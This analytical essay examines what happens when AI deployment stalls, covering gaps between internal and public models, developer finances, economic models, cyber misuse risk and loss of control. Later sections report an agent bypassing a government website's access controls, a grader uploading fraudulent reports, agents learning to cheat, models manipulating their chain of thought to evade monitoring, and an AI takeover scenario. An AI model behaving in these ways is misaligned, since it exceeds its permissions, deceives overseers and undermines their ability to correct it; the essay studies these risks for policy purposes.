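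The hacking skills are the exception. Anthropic has never offered the public a Mythos model without the cyber safeguards, and in October it made Glasswing a permanent scheme with three tiers of access, which security professionals can apply for. A company can release a model to everyone in June and still be withholding one of its capabilities in the autumn. If that pattern continues, asking whether a model has been released will become less useful than asking which capabilities are available and to whom.

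### Is the gap widening?

The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models was at least 105 days just before Fable 5 came out, then fell to almost nothing for most tasks. In mid-July, when Model 2 was in use and Fable was back on sale, the gap was about a month by the company's index and longer for AI research. Nobody has published a comparable figure since.

Mills's report of 24 November suggests that the gap has grown a lot. The sources called the unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said they were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many of the staff doubted that the companies could ever release such models safely, though some thought researchers would solve the problem.

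Some public evidence supports the claim about power. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. These results show that the internal models are extremely good at mathematics, but we can't tell from them how far ahead of released models they are at anything else, or how much of the success came from running them for far longer than a paying customer would.

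The rest of the evidence is thin. More than two dozen people is a lot of sources for a news story, but they are anonymous, they work at or around two companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. "Far more powerful" is not a measurement. The companies also have mixed motives, since a reputation for having an astonishing unreleased model can help a company with investors, and Anthropic listed its shares this autumn. Mythos Preview is the only model in the table with a published date of first internal use, so for the others even the length of the gap in days is partly guesswork.

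The gap probably has widened since the summer, because both the anonymous accounts and the mathematical results suggest it, and no public evidence suggests otherwise. It could close again with the next release, as it did in June. But some of the people Mills spoke to favour permanently keeping frontier models inside the companies and selling outsiders only products built on them, for example in science and mathematics. Either company could adopt that policy without telling anyone how far ahead its internal models were.

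## Would AI development slow down if deployment did?

Apart from a few short pauses, the developers that held models back in 2026 kept training new ones. They could afford this because customers were still buying their other models and investors expected many more customers. A longer or more widespread stall in deployment might cut off that money. If AI development depends on deployment, a stall also slows the growth of dangerous capabilities and gives people time to prepare; otherwise, those capabilities keep growing in models the public can't use.

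Deployment helps development in three ways. Developers buy chips with money from customers and from investors who expect future revenue. They also get data from users, whose requests show where a model fails. Finally, their engineers learn things from running a model for millions of people that they don't learn from tests.

### Who pays for the chips

More revenue lets AI companies buy more chips, which help them make better models, which bring in more revenue. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold.

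Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and most of it came from customers paying for the text its models process (MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026)). OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in one quarter to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Both companies still had quarterly operating losses, cited as $13.5 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives a lower figure for OpenAI, $10.9 billion, perhaps because the two articles rely on newspapers that counted costs differently.

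Adding each company's loss to its revenue gives a rough figure for its spending:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss | $10.9–13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Implied spending | $21–23.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Share of spending covered by revenue | 43–48% | 97% |
| Cut in spending if revenue halved and the loss stayed the same | 21–24% | 48% |

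Anthropic is therefore more exposed to a loss of customers than OpenAI, as long as OpenAI's investors keep funding it, which they might not. OpenAI is on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November (EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that the company has now cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, although it has committed to $750 billion of computing infrastructure through 2030. Two months of flat revenue don't establish that growth has stalled, but they suggest that investment can fall soon after customer spending stops growing.

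Chips already on order would keep arriving for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind chips and data centres for Anthropic, which announced the plan when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders provided the money because Anthropic had promised years of lease payments, and because Google and the chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. If Anthropic defaulted on the chips, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale, so someone else would probably end up using them.

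In the short run, losing customers could even speed up research, because the chips that served them can run experiments instead. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, says the company can move its computing power between developing models, internal use and serving customers, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

OpenAI saw something similar within its own research after it tightened security around its Astra model in August. According to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week, but extra work on other models made up about 85% of the decline. Those figures imply that total chip use fell by only about 2%.

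### What developers learn from users

Thousands of firms using a coding model will run it on strange old software that its developer would never have thought to test it on. If the firms share the failures with the developer, the developer can train the next model on them. The developer's engineers also learn how to run the model cheaply and which faults appear only under heavy use.

Developers can get part of this experience from their own staff, mostly in the fields where the staff work. A company of programmers and AI researchers can learn a lot in-house about coding, computer security and AI research, but much less about treating patients or running a warehouse. A stall in deployment could therefore hold back many useful skills more than it holds back hacking or AI research, which are among the skills that matter most for catastrophic risk.

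### RAND's model of two economies

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models the link between deployment and development. It imagines two competing economies with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a human can. The model follows the leader's advantage over the follower in three things: the quality of its AI technology (x), how intensively its economy uses AI (z) and its hardware (h). Each is a difference in logarithms, so 0 means that the two sides are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these yearly rates:

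- technology: a·x + β·min(z, h)
- deployment: ρ·x + b·z, minus a penalty if z is greater than h
- hardware: μ·y + c·h

y is the gap in income. The numbers a, b and c describe how each gap changes on its own, and a negative value means the follower catches up. β is learning by doing, or how strongly wider use improves the technology. ρ is how strongly better technology widens use, and μ is how much of any extra income goes into hardware. The term min(z, h) means that a country learns nothing from deployment it lacks the hardware to run.

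Suppose the two sides start with equal technology, but one deploys so much less AI that the other has twice its effective workforce, counting people and AI together. Then z is 0.69. If hardware is plentiful and β is 0.1, the side that deploys more pulls ahead in technology by about 7% in the first year. If β is 0.9, its technology is nearly twice as good as the other side's after a year, and if β is 0, deploying less doesn't put a side behind in technology. Sytsma tries every value of β from 0 to 1 because there is no precedent for estimating it. The model therefore shows what would follow from a strong or weak link between deployment and development, but not how strong the link actually is.

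Technology and deployment can also reinforce each other. Even if a and b are both negative, the gaps widen whenever β·ρ is greater than a·b. Suppose a and b are both −0.2, so a·b is 0.04. With β and ρ at 0.1, β·ρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up, but with both at 0.9, it is 0.81 and the leader pulls further ahead. A leader that stops deploying gives up this advantage.

The leader may not need the advantage if its AI can improve itself, which the model represents with a positive value of *a*. The technology gap then grows even if the leader deploys no more than the follower. When *a* is 0.5, the highest value Sytsma uses, *x* doubles about every 17 months.

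Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with random parameter values. In 2,024 of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those involved self-improving AI. Of the other 82, 80 came from reinvesting income in hardware and two from the loop between technology and deployment alone. The 96% partly reflects the range Sytsma chose for the parameter *a*, which was positive in about 62% of all draws.

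The simulations also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Restricting the leader's deployment, for example by keeping its AI out of other countries' markets, prevented fewer than 1% of the hundredfold gaps when AI improved itself and 10% to 19% when it didn't. The strongest package of limits on the leader's research and hardware prevented 12% when AI improved itself and 93% when it didn't. In this model, then, outside restrictions do little to stop a leader whose AI is already improving itself.

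We can learn little from these results about a worldwide stall, because the model tracks only the gaps between two economies. If both deployed less by the same amount, the gaps would not change, even if AI progress slowed everywhere. The model also assumes that AGI works reliably and leaves out misuse and loss of control.

### What could replace public deployment

A developer with no outside users can still use its models for AI research. By OpenAI's own count, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human researchers by mid-August. That doesn't mean the agents were three times as useful, because they did very little of the high-level planning, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

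The November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks involved in running models. The article also reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but this estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

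METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check on such figures, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks.

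Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks 80% is too high an estimate of AI's share of the acceleration. Faster researchers need more computing power to test their ideas, so Anthropic had good reason to buy more, and counting that extra computing power brings AI's share below half. The disagreement matters if deployment stalls, because a company that loses its customers can keep its AI researchers but may not be able to keep paying for the extra chips.

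Selling narrow products is another substitute. A developer could use a withheld model to design drugs or find flaws in software and sell only the results, as some of the employees Mills interviewed would prefer. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers using its models directly. Replacing even half of it would take about $8.5 billion in sales of narrow products every quarter.

Governments could also fund AI development, as they funded nuclear warheads without relying on revenue from nuclear power. The $45 billion that OpenAI expects to burn this year is roughly 0.15% of American GDP, which a government could afford if it thought its security was at stake. Companies with other large businesses could also continue, as Google can pay for AI research with its advertising income.

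### How much AI help would make up for lost revenue?

Suppose a developer loses half its revenue, halves the computing power it uses for research and keeps all its staff. How much more would its AI have to help the staff for research to continue at the same pace?

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a simple formula for the pace of progress in algorithms, where L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments:

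pace = L^0.55 × C^0.45

1. Set L, C and the pace before the loss to 1.
2. Halving C gives a pace of 0.5^0.45, or 0.73. Without more help from AI, research slows by 27%.
3. If AI multiplies the work of the staff by g, the pace is g^0.55 × 0.73. This equals 1 when g is about 1.76.

So the AI has to make the staff about 1.8 times as productive as they were before the loss with whatever AI help they had then.

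Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to increasingly large training runs. A developer short of money might have to stop enlarging its training runs, and algorithmic research would then have to go 1.5 times as fast to keep overall progress steady. The exponents are also uncertain, and Redwood Research considers both alternatives in this table somewhat plausible.

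| Exponents for labour and computing power | g needed to keep algorithms on pace | g needed if training runs grow half as fast | g needed if training runs stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 5.0 | 10.6 | 19.5 |

For comparison, Redwood Research guessed that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast as they would have been without AI, while the company's own survey suggested a factor of four. Neither number is g, which counts only the help added after the loss, but they give an idea of the scale. Another generation or two of models looks likely to reach a factor of 1.8 but not 19.5.

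The formula may also overstate how much AI labour can do, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If researchers need a large experiment to test each idea, having more ideas is of little use. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is lower when the replacement is poor. Redwood Research's formula sets it to 1. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With the same weights on labour and computing power, an elasticity of 0.7 raises the first break-even factor from 1.8 to about 2.2, and 0.5 raises it to 5.5. Below about 0.46, no amount of AI labour would be enough to break even.

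Nobody knows the right value for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two versions of such a model to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and the two gave different answers.

Halving research computing power is also a harsh assumption. If OpenAI lost half its revenue but its investors kept covering the same losses, it would have to cut spending by about a quarter. Cutting research computing power by the same fraction would lower the first break-even factor to 1.25.

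The stall still slows a developer that breaks even. With the same AI and all its revenue, the developer would have gone 1.37 times as fast as before instead of keeping the same pace. In Redwood Research's formula, halving the computing power always cuts the pace of research by 27%, however good the AI is. A stall that cuts revenue would therefore probably slow development compared with a world without the stall, but dangerous capabilities could still grow as fast as they do today, or faster.

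Losing half of all revenue fits severe slow adoption better than withheld release. A developer that withholds its best model can keep selling the previous one, and it loses customers mainly if a rival releases something better. Withholding a model for a year might hardly slow the developer's AI research.

Whether development slows also depends on why deployment stalled. A hospital that can't insure its use of AI stops paying for it, but does nothing else to limit research. Developers' doubts about safety can slow both training and release. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. But Pachocki also thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build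 defences. A company that accepts that argument has a reason to keep developing models it never intends to sell.

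## Would a stall lower the risk of misuse, and for how long?

Developers can go on building dangerous capabilities during a stall, but criminals can only misuse the ones they can reach. When a company withholds a model, fewer people can attack anyone with it, and defenders get time to prepare. Slow adoption gives no such protection, because attackers can simply buy the model. (The people who control a withheld model could misuse it themselves, but that is a problem of concentrated power.)

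### What attackers would gain

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research, and AISI did not plant a way in. The models start without a login and have to gain administrator control of the research systems. By 1 December two OpenAI models had done this in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

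*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, a criminal gang could easily afford such an attack at ten times the price.

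AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Both models are sold to the public with safeguards on, so the public lacks only the unguarded versions. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors risky accounts, so the true figure may be much lower, but withholding the model would prevent such attempts altogether.

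The argument for withholding is even stronger in cryptography. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out". In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued three days before the announcement, eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch.

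If the developers had released those models without restrictions, customers might have found the same weaknesses before banks and governments started to prepare. But two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could too. Their statement points out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

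### A model of cautious adoption

Economists have formalised the case for buying time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will cause a disaster. The probability that it eventually will is μ, and if so, the disaster arrives at random at a rate of λ per year. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident:

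dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05 per year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

A disaster damages every sector that uses the new technology, and the damage grows with the technology's capability. Some sectors can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils. If all sectors are equally suited to the new technology, a sector should switch once

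Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. ρ is the rate at which society discounts future output, δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of a disaster (μλ) times η times the value lost.

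Gradual adoption is best because it limits how many sectors can get stuck while society is still learning about the danger. The table gives the year a sector should switch if no disaster has happened, calculated using the formula and the paper's example values (ρ = 4%, g_O = 2%, η = 0.5, and equal quality at the start).

| Damage as a multiple of output | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
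|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| 3 | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| 5 | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Faster growth means that the safest sectors should adopt the technology sooner but the more dangerous ones should wait longer. They should wait because a disaster does more harm when the technology is more capable, and because a few years' delay gives up little of the total benefit if output will grow almost as fast as society discounts it. The case for waiting longer depends on large damages, and where the damage would be smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

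Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

An important limitation of the model for studying misuse is that damage occurs only in sectors that use the technology. If no sector adopts it, there is no damage, no matter who has it. That is a reasonable assumption for chatbots in schools but not for hacking, because a criminal can use a stolen AI system against a hospital that has never bought any AI. In the model, society also learns about the danger at the same speed however few people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up this learning, which would be a reason to allow some early use.

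### The risk of waiting too long

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that stagnation can increase total risk. In their theory, the danger comes from the level of technology a society has reached, so the longer it stays at a dangerous level, the more likely a catastrophe becomes. Faster progress shortens that period and also makes society richer, and so more willing to give up some consumption for safety. Acemoglu and Lensman describe an earlier version of the theory, by Aschenbrenner alone, in which the risk rises at first and then falls once enough research goes into reducing it.

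If the risk of catastrophe is h per year for T years, the total risk is 1 − e^(−hT). Ten years at 1% a year gives a total of 9.5%. If a stall cuts the yearly risk to 0.4% but makes the dangerous period last 40 years, the total rises to 14.8%, even though each year is safer. A stall lowers the total only if it cuts the yearly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the dangerous period.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell discuss technological progress in general, so their argument applies best to a stall that also holds back defences such as vaccines and secure software. Withholding a model's hacking skills from criminals while defenders use them could shorten the dangerous period.

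### How far behind are open-weight models?

Withholding a model protects against misuse only until attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards, most likely an open-weight one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on a general index from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. *Open-weight models*, also from Epoch AI, puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

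The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can train for tests they can see. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi-K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks published by Kimi-K3's maker. Fable 5 had come out only five weeks earlier.

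If the cyber lag stays the same, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-May and mid-June 2027. This is a rough forecast based on past averages. Attackers would wait longer after a model first works if its developer kept it in-house for a few months before release. But an extra month of withholding may give defenders less than an extra month, because developers of open-weight models keep working in the meantime.

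Criminals already use weaker models. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC partly blamed cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC saw no new capability in their tools. So AI is making ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, but the rise isn't evidence that criminals have frontier hacking skills.

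### Theft, copying and cheaper training

Theft of the model can end the protection from a stall much sooner. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running a frontier model takes only a small cluster of chips, so a thief needs far less hardware than the developer needed to train it. If nobody notices the theft, defenders may still believe they have months to prepare.

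Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. They need access to the original model, so withholding it makes distillation much harder. Slow adoption in places like hospitals and banks doesn't have this effect, because rivals can still buy access. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. If rivals depend heavily on distillation, withholding could lengthen the open-weight lag, but nobody knows by how much.

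Finally, better algorithms make it cheaper to train a model of the same ability. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs $300 million of computing today would need about $11 million after three years. At the fastest, it would need $5 million after one year. So even if nobody steals, copies or publishes a model, withholding it probably can't keep its capabilities from others for decades unless AI research also slows down.

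### Can defenders finish in time?

For the cryptographic weaknesses, we can compare the attackers' delay with the time defenders need. If attackers rediscover the weaknesses M months after the announcement and an organisation takes D months to switch to the new standards, the organisation is exposed for D − M months, or not at all if D is smaller than M.

The table uses three values of M: the general open-weight lag of 4 months, the cyber lag of about 6.5 months, and 12 months in case secrecy slows rivals. The bank and the water utility are hypothetical.

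| Organisation | Months needed | Exposed if M = 4 | Exposed if M = 6.5 | Exposed if M = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI, finishing at the end of June 2027 | 7 | 3 months | Half a month | Not exposed |
| Bank | 18 | 14 months | 11.5 months | 6 months |
| Water utility | 36 | 32 months | 29.5 months | 24 months |

The AI companies have a good chance of finishing in time, but the utility doesn't in any of these cases. The open-weight lag is only a rough guide to how long it takes to break cryptography. The real M could be smaller, because the companies found the weaknesses before announcing them and rivals may already be close. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching won't protect messages that someone has already copied and stored.

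Speeding up repairs can help as much as delaying attackers. Suppose the number of vulnerable systems halves every six months. After 6.5 months, 47% are still vulnerable. If a longer stall doubled the attackers' wait to 13 months, only 22% would be. But if defenders worked twice as fast, they would reach 22% in the original 6.5 months.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to get fixes installed quickly as well as write them.

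### Restriction or resilience?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They consider restricting access brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Governments could control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the basic techniques of AI are widely known, and hostile states can match the most advanced models within months. To enforce the restrictions, a government would have to control open-weight models, paid access and perhaps the movement of researchers.

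They point out that society didn't respond to internet worms by restricting access to computers. Companies improved browsers and operating systems, installed fixes more quickly, and paid people who reported flaws. Automated tools have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years. These tools are freely available, but defenders have an advantage because they have deeper access to their own systems.

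Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful, since for a while teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time. So their argument is mainly against relying on restriction.

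Defensive work is slow, which is a serious objection to relying on resilience instead. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital, for example, must make sure an automated repair won't shut down a ward. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that attackers avoid the slow process of organisational adoption, and that the US government has done little to improve resilience. If resilience takes years, a few months of restricted access are worth having, provided defenders use the time.

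Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI does have a physical chokepoint. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and most of those chips sit in relatively few large data centres. Governments could therefore track chips and limit large training runs. Barnett also argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrict AI, because releasing a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government can later relax rules that are too strict.

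However, Barnett's plan would prevent developers from training the most dangerous models, so it offers much less support for a stall in which they train such models but don't release them. Barnett thinks that it could be infeasible to prove to other countries that every copy of a trained model has been deleted, and that containing a trained model would mean monitoring even small groups of chips.

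How much a stall lowers the risk of misuse depends mainly on what defenders do during the delay. The NCSC's annual report calls for urgent investment in resilience, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that AI was already helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Restriction is much more useful if defenders make repairs on this scale than if they treat the delay as a reason to wait.

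### If the stall ends suddenly

A stall can make misuse more damaging once attackers get hold of the withheld models. Suppose each month of AI progress makes another 100 software flaws easy to find, and defenders can fix 100 a month once they know about them. If developers release models steadily, defenders never have more than about a month's work waiting. If developers instead withhold their models for a year and someone then leaks the best one, attackers can suddenly find 1,200 flaws, which defenders need a year to fix. Defenders avoid this backlog if they have access to the models during that year, as some did through Project Glasswing, and use it to fix the flaws.

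The stall might end through theft, a strong open-weight release, a change of government policy or a breakthrough that makes training much cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a breakthrough would do more damage in a society that had relied on restricting AI and neglected to build resilience. Outsiders would also find it hard to predict how much the available AI would improve when the stall ended, because they wouldn't know how far ahead the withheld models were.

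Steady release gives people other chances to prepare. Insurers learn from small losses, companies discover which safeguards fail, and politicians see what current models can do before the next model arrives. But this helps only if people respond to the warnings and the early incidents are small enough to survive. A long series of minor attacks would also do real harm that a stall might have prevented.

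*Beware delaying public deployment* concludes that delay lowers misuse risk in the near term, has an unclear effect in the medium term and probably raises the risk in the long term. Permanently giving defenders better models than the public might lower the risk for longer, but it would require discipline and cost developers a lot of money. They would also have to avoid a large jump in public capability later, which a thief or a rival could cause.

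### Why biology is different from software

The case for withholding is in several ways stronger for biology than for hacking. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a government can't protect a population from a new virus that quickly. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast but still longer than the current open-weight lag. Vaccine makers also can't start on a vaccine for an unknown virus during a stall, although governments can prepare general defences such as better ventilation and spare factory capacity.

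Defenders also can't rely on learning from small incidents as much in biology as in cybersecurity. A bank can learn from a failed hacking attempt, but a virus released in an early attack might spread around the world.

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes a similar distinction. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in software, but a developer can block dangerous biological requests with less harm to defenders. Both the owner of a piece of code and a thief might ask a model to find its flaws, whereas far fewer people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus more deadly. A developer may therefore be able to release most of a model's abilities while withholding the most dangerous biological ones. Filters that are too broad still frustrate honest users, as happened when Fable 5 returned and refused basic biology questions.

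Withholding part of a model doesn't help once an equally capable open-weight model is available. But a biological attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and laboratory skill. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and other biological products, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. A supplier can refuse a suspicious order whichever AI model the customer used to plan it.

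## Would a stall lower the risk of losing control of AI?

Withholding a model from release does much less to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse, and it may even do harm. Criminals need access to a model to misuse it, but its developer can lose control of it before anyone else has used it. Slow adoption is more likely to reduce the risk of losing control, because people who rarely use AI don't depend on it and hand few decisions over to it.

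### Why a check before release may come too late

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, argues against the common policy of testing a finished model and not releasing it until it passes. It begins with a simplified account of an AI takeover. A company uses a model in-house to develop a more capable one, then releases the new model. If the new model has the goal of taking over and the ability to do so, it takes over. Otherwise the company uses it to develop the next model, and the cycle repeats.

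The author's example is the project's own scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, a superintelligent successor with the wrong goals. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, more than two years after people's last good chance to intervene. Only the leading company and a few senior officials see the rapid progress as it happens, which is partly why nobody acts effectively.

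A company could decide never to release a model capable of taking over. The author doubts that the company would stick to this decision, partly because such a model might be good enough at politics to persuade people to release it.

Much of the law also applies only when a model is released. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they offer a frontier model to the public, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from the start of 2027. The author worries that such rules delay release while in-house use continues.

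### Do AI models pass on their faults?

The argument works only if successors inherit the faults of the models that build them. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to write code and generate data long before the public had anything like it, so an unreleased model probably helped build later ones. In its spring risk assessment, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, although it had seen the model take actions it shouldn't have to complete tasks.

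Faults could spread most easily through grading. Developers use AI models to score the work of models in training, which learn to repeat whatever scores well. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI grader did not consistently flag this as a problem. In October another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that OpenAI's agents learned to cheat because earlier graders had missed cheating and rewarded it.

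Bad habits can spread this way without any model having a secret plan. A model that deliberately built its own goals into its successor would be far more dangerous, but these cases are not evidence of that. People still do nearly all the high-level research planning at OpenAI, which gives them a chance to notice a project going wrong.

That chance may shrink. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects AI to increasingly drive its own development. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without written reasoning.

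### The author's own doubts

*Beware delaying public deployment* identifies help to rival developers as its most serious worry about release. With that help, dangerous AI arrives sooner, and the leading developer has less time to stop and investigate a worrying result. The paper's guess is that the benefits of release outweigh this.

Using a model in-house may also help its developer judge whether the model is safe. The author gives this some weight but would rather new models start in a setting with lower stakes than AI research. A delay in release could also be a first step towards slowing the research itself. The order against Fable 5, for example, also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the model. If people support delays for this reason, the author hopes they will admit it, at least to themselves.

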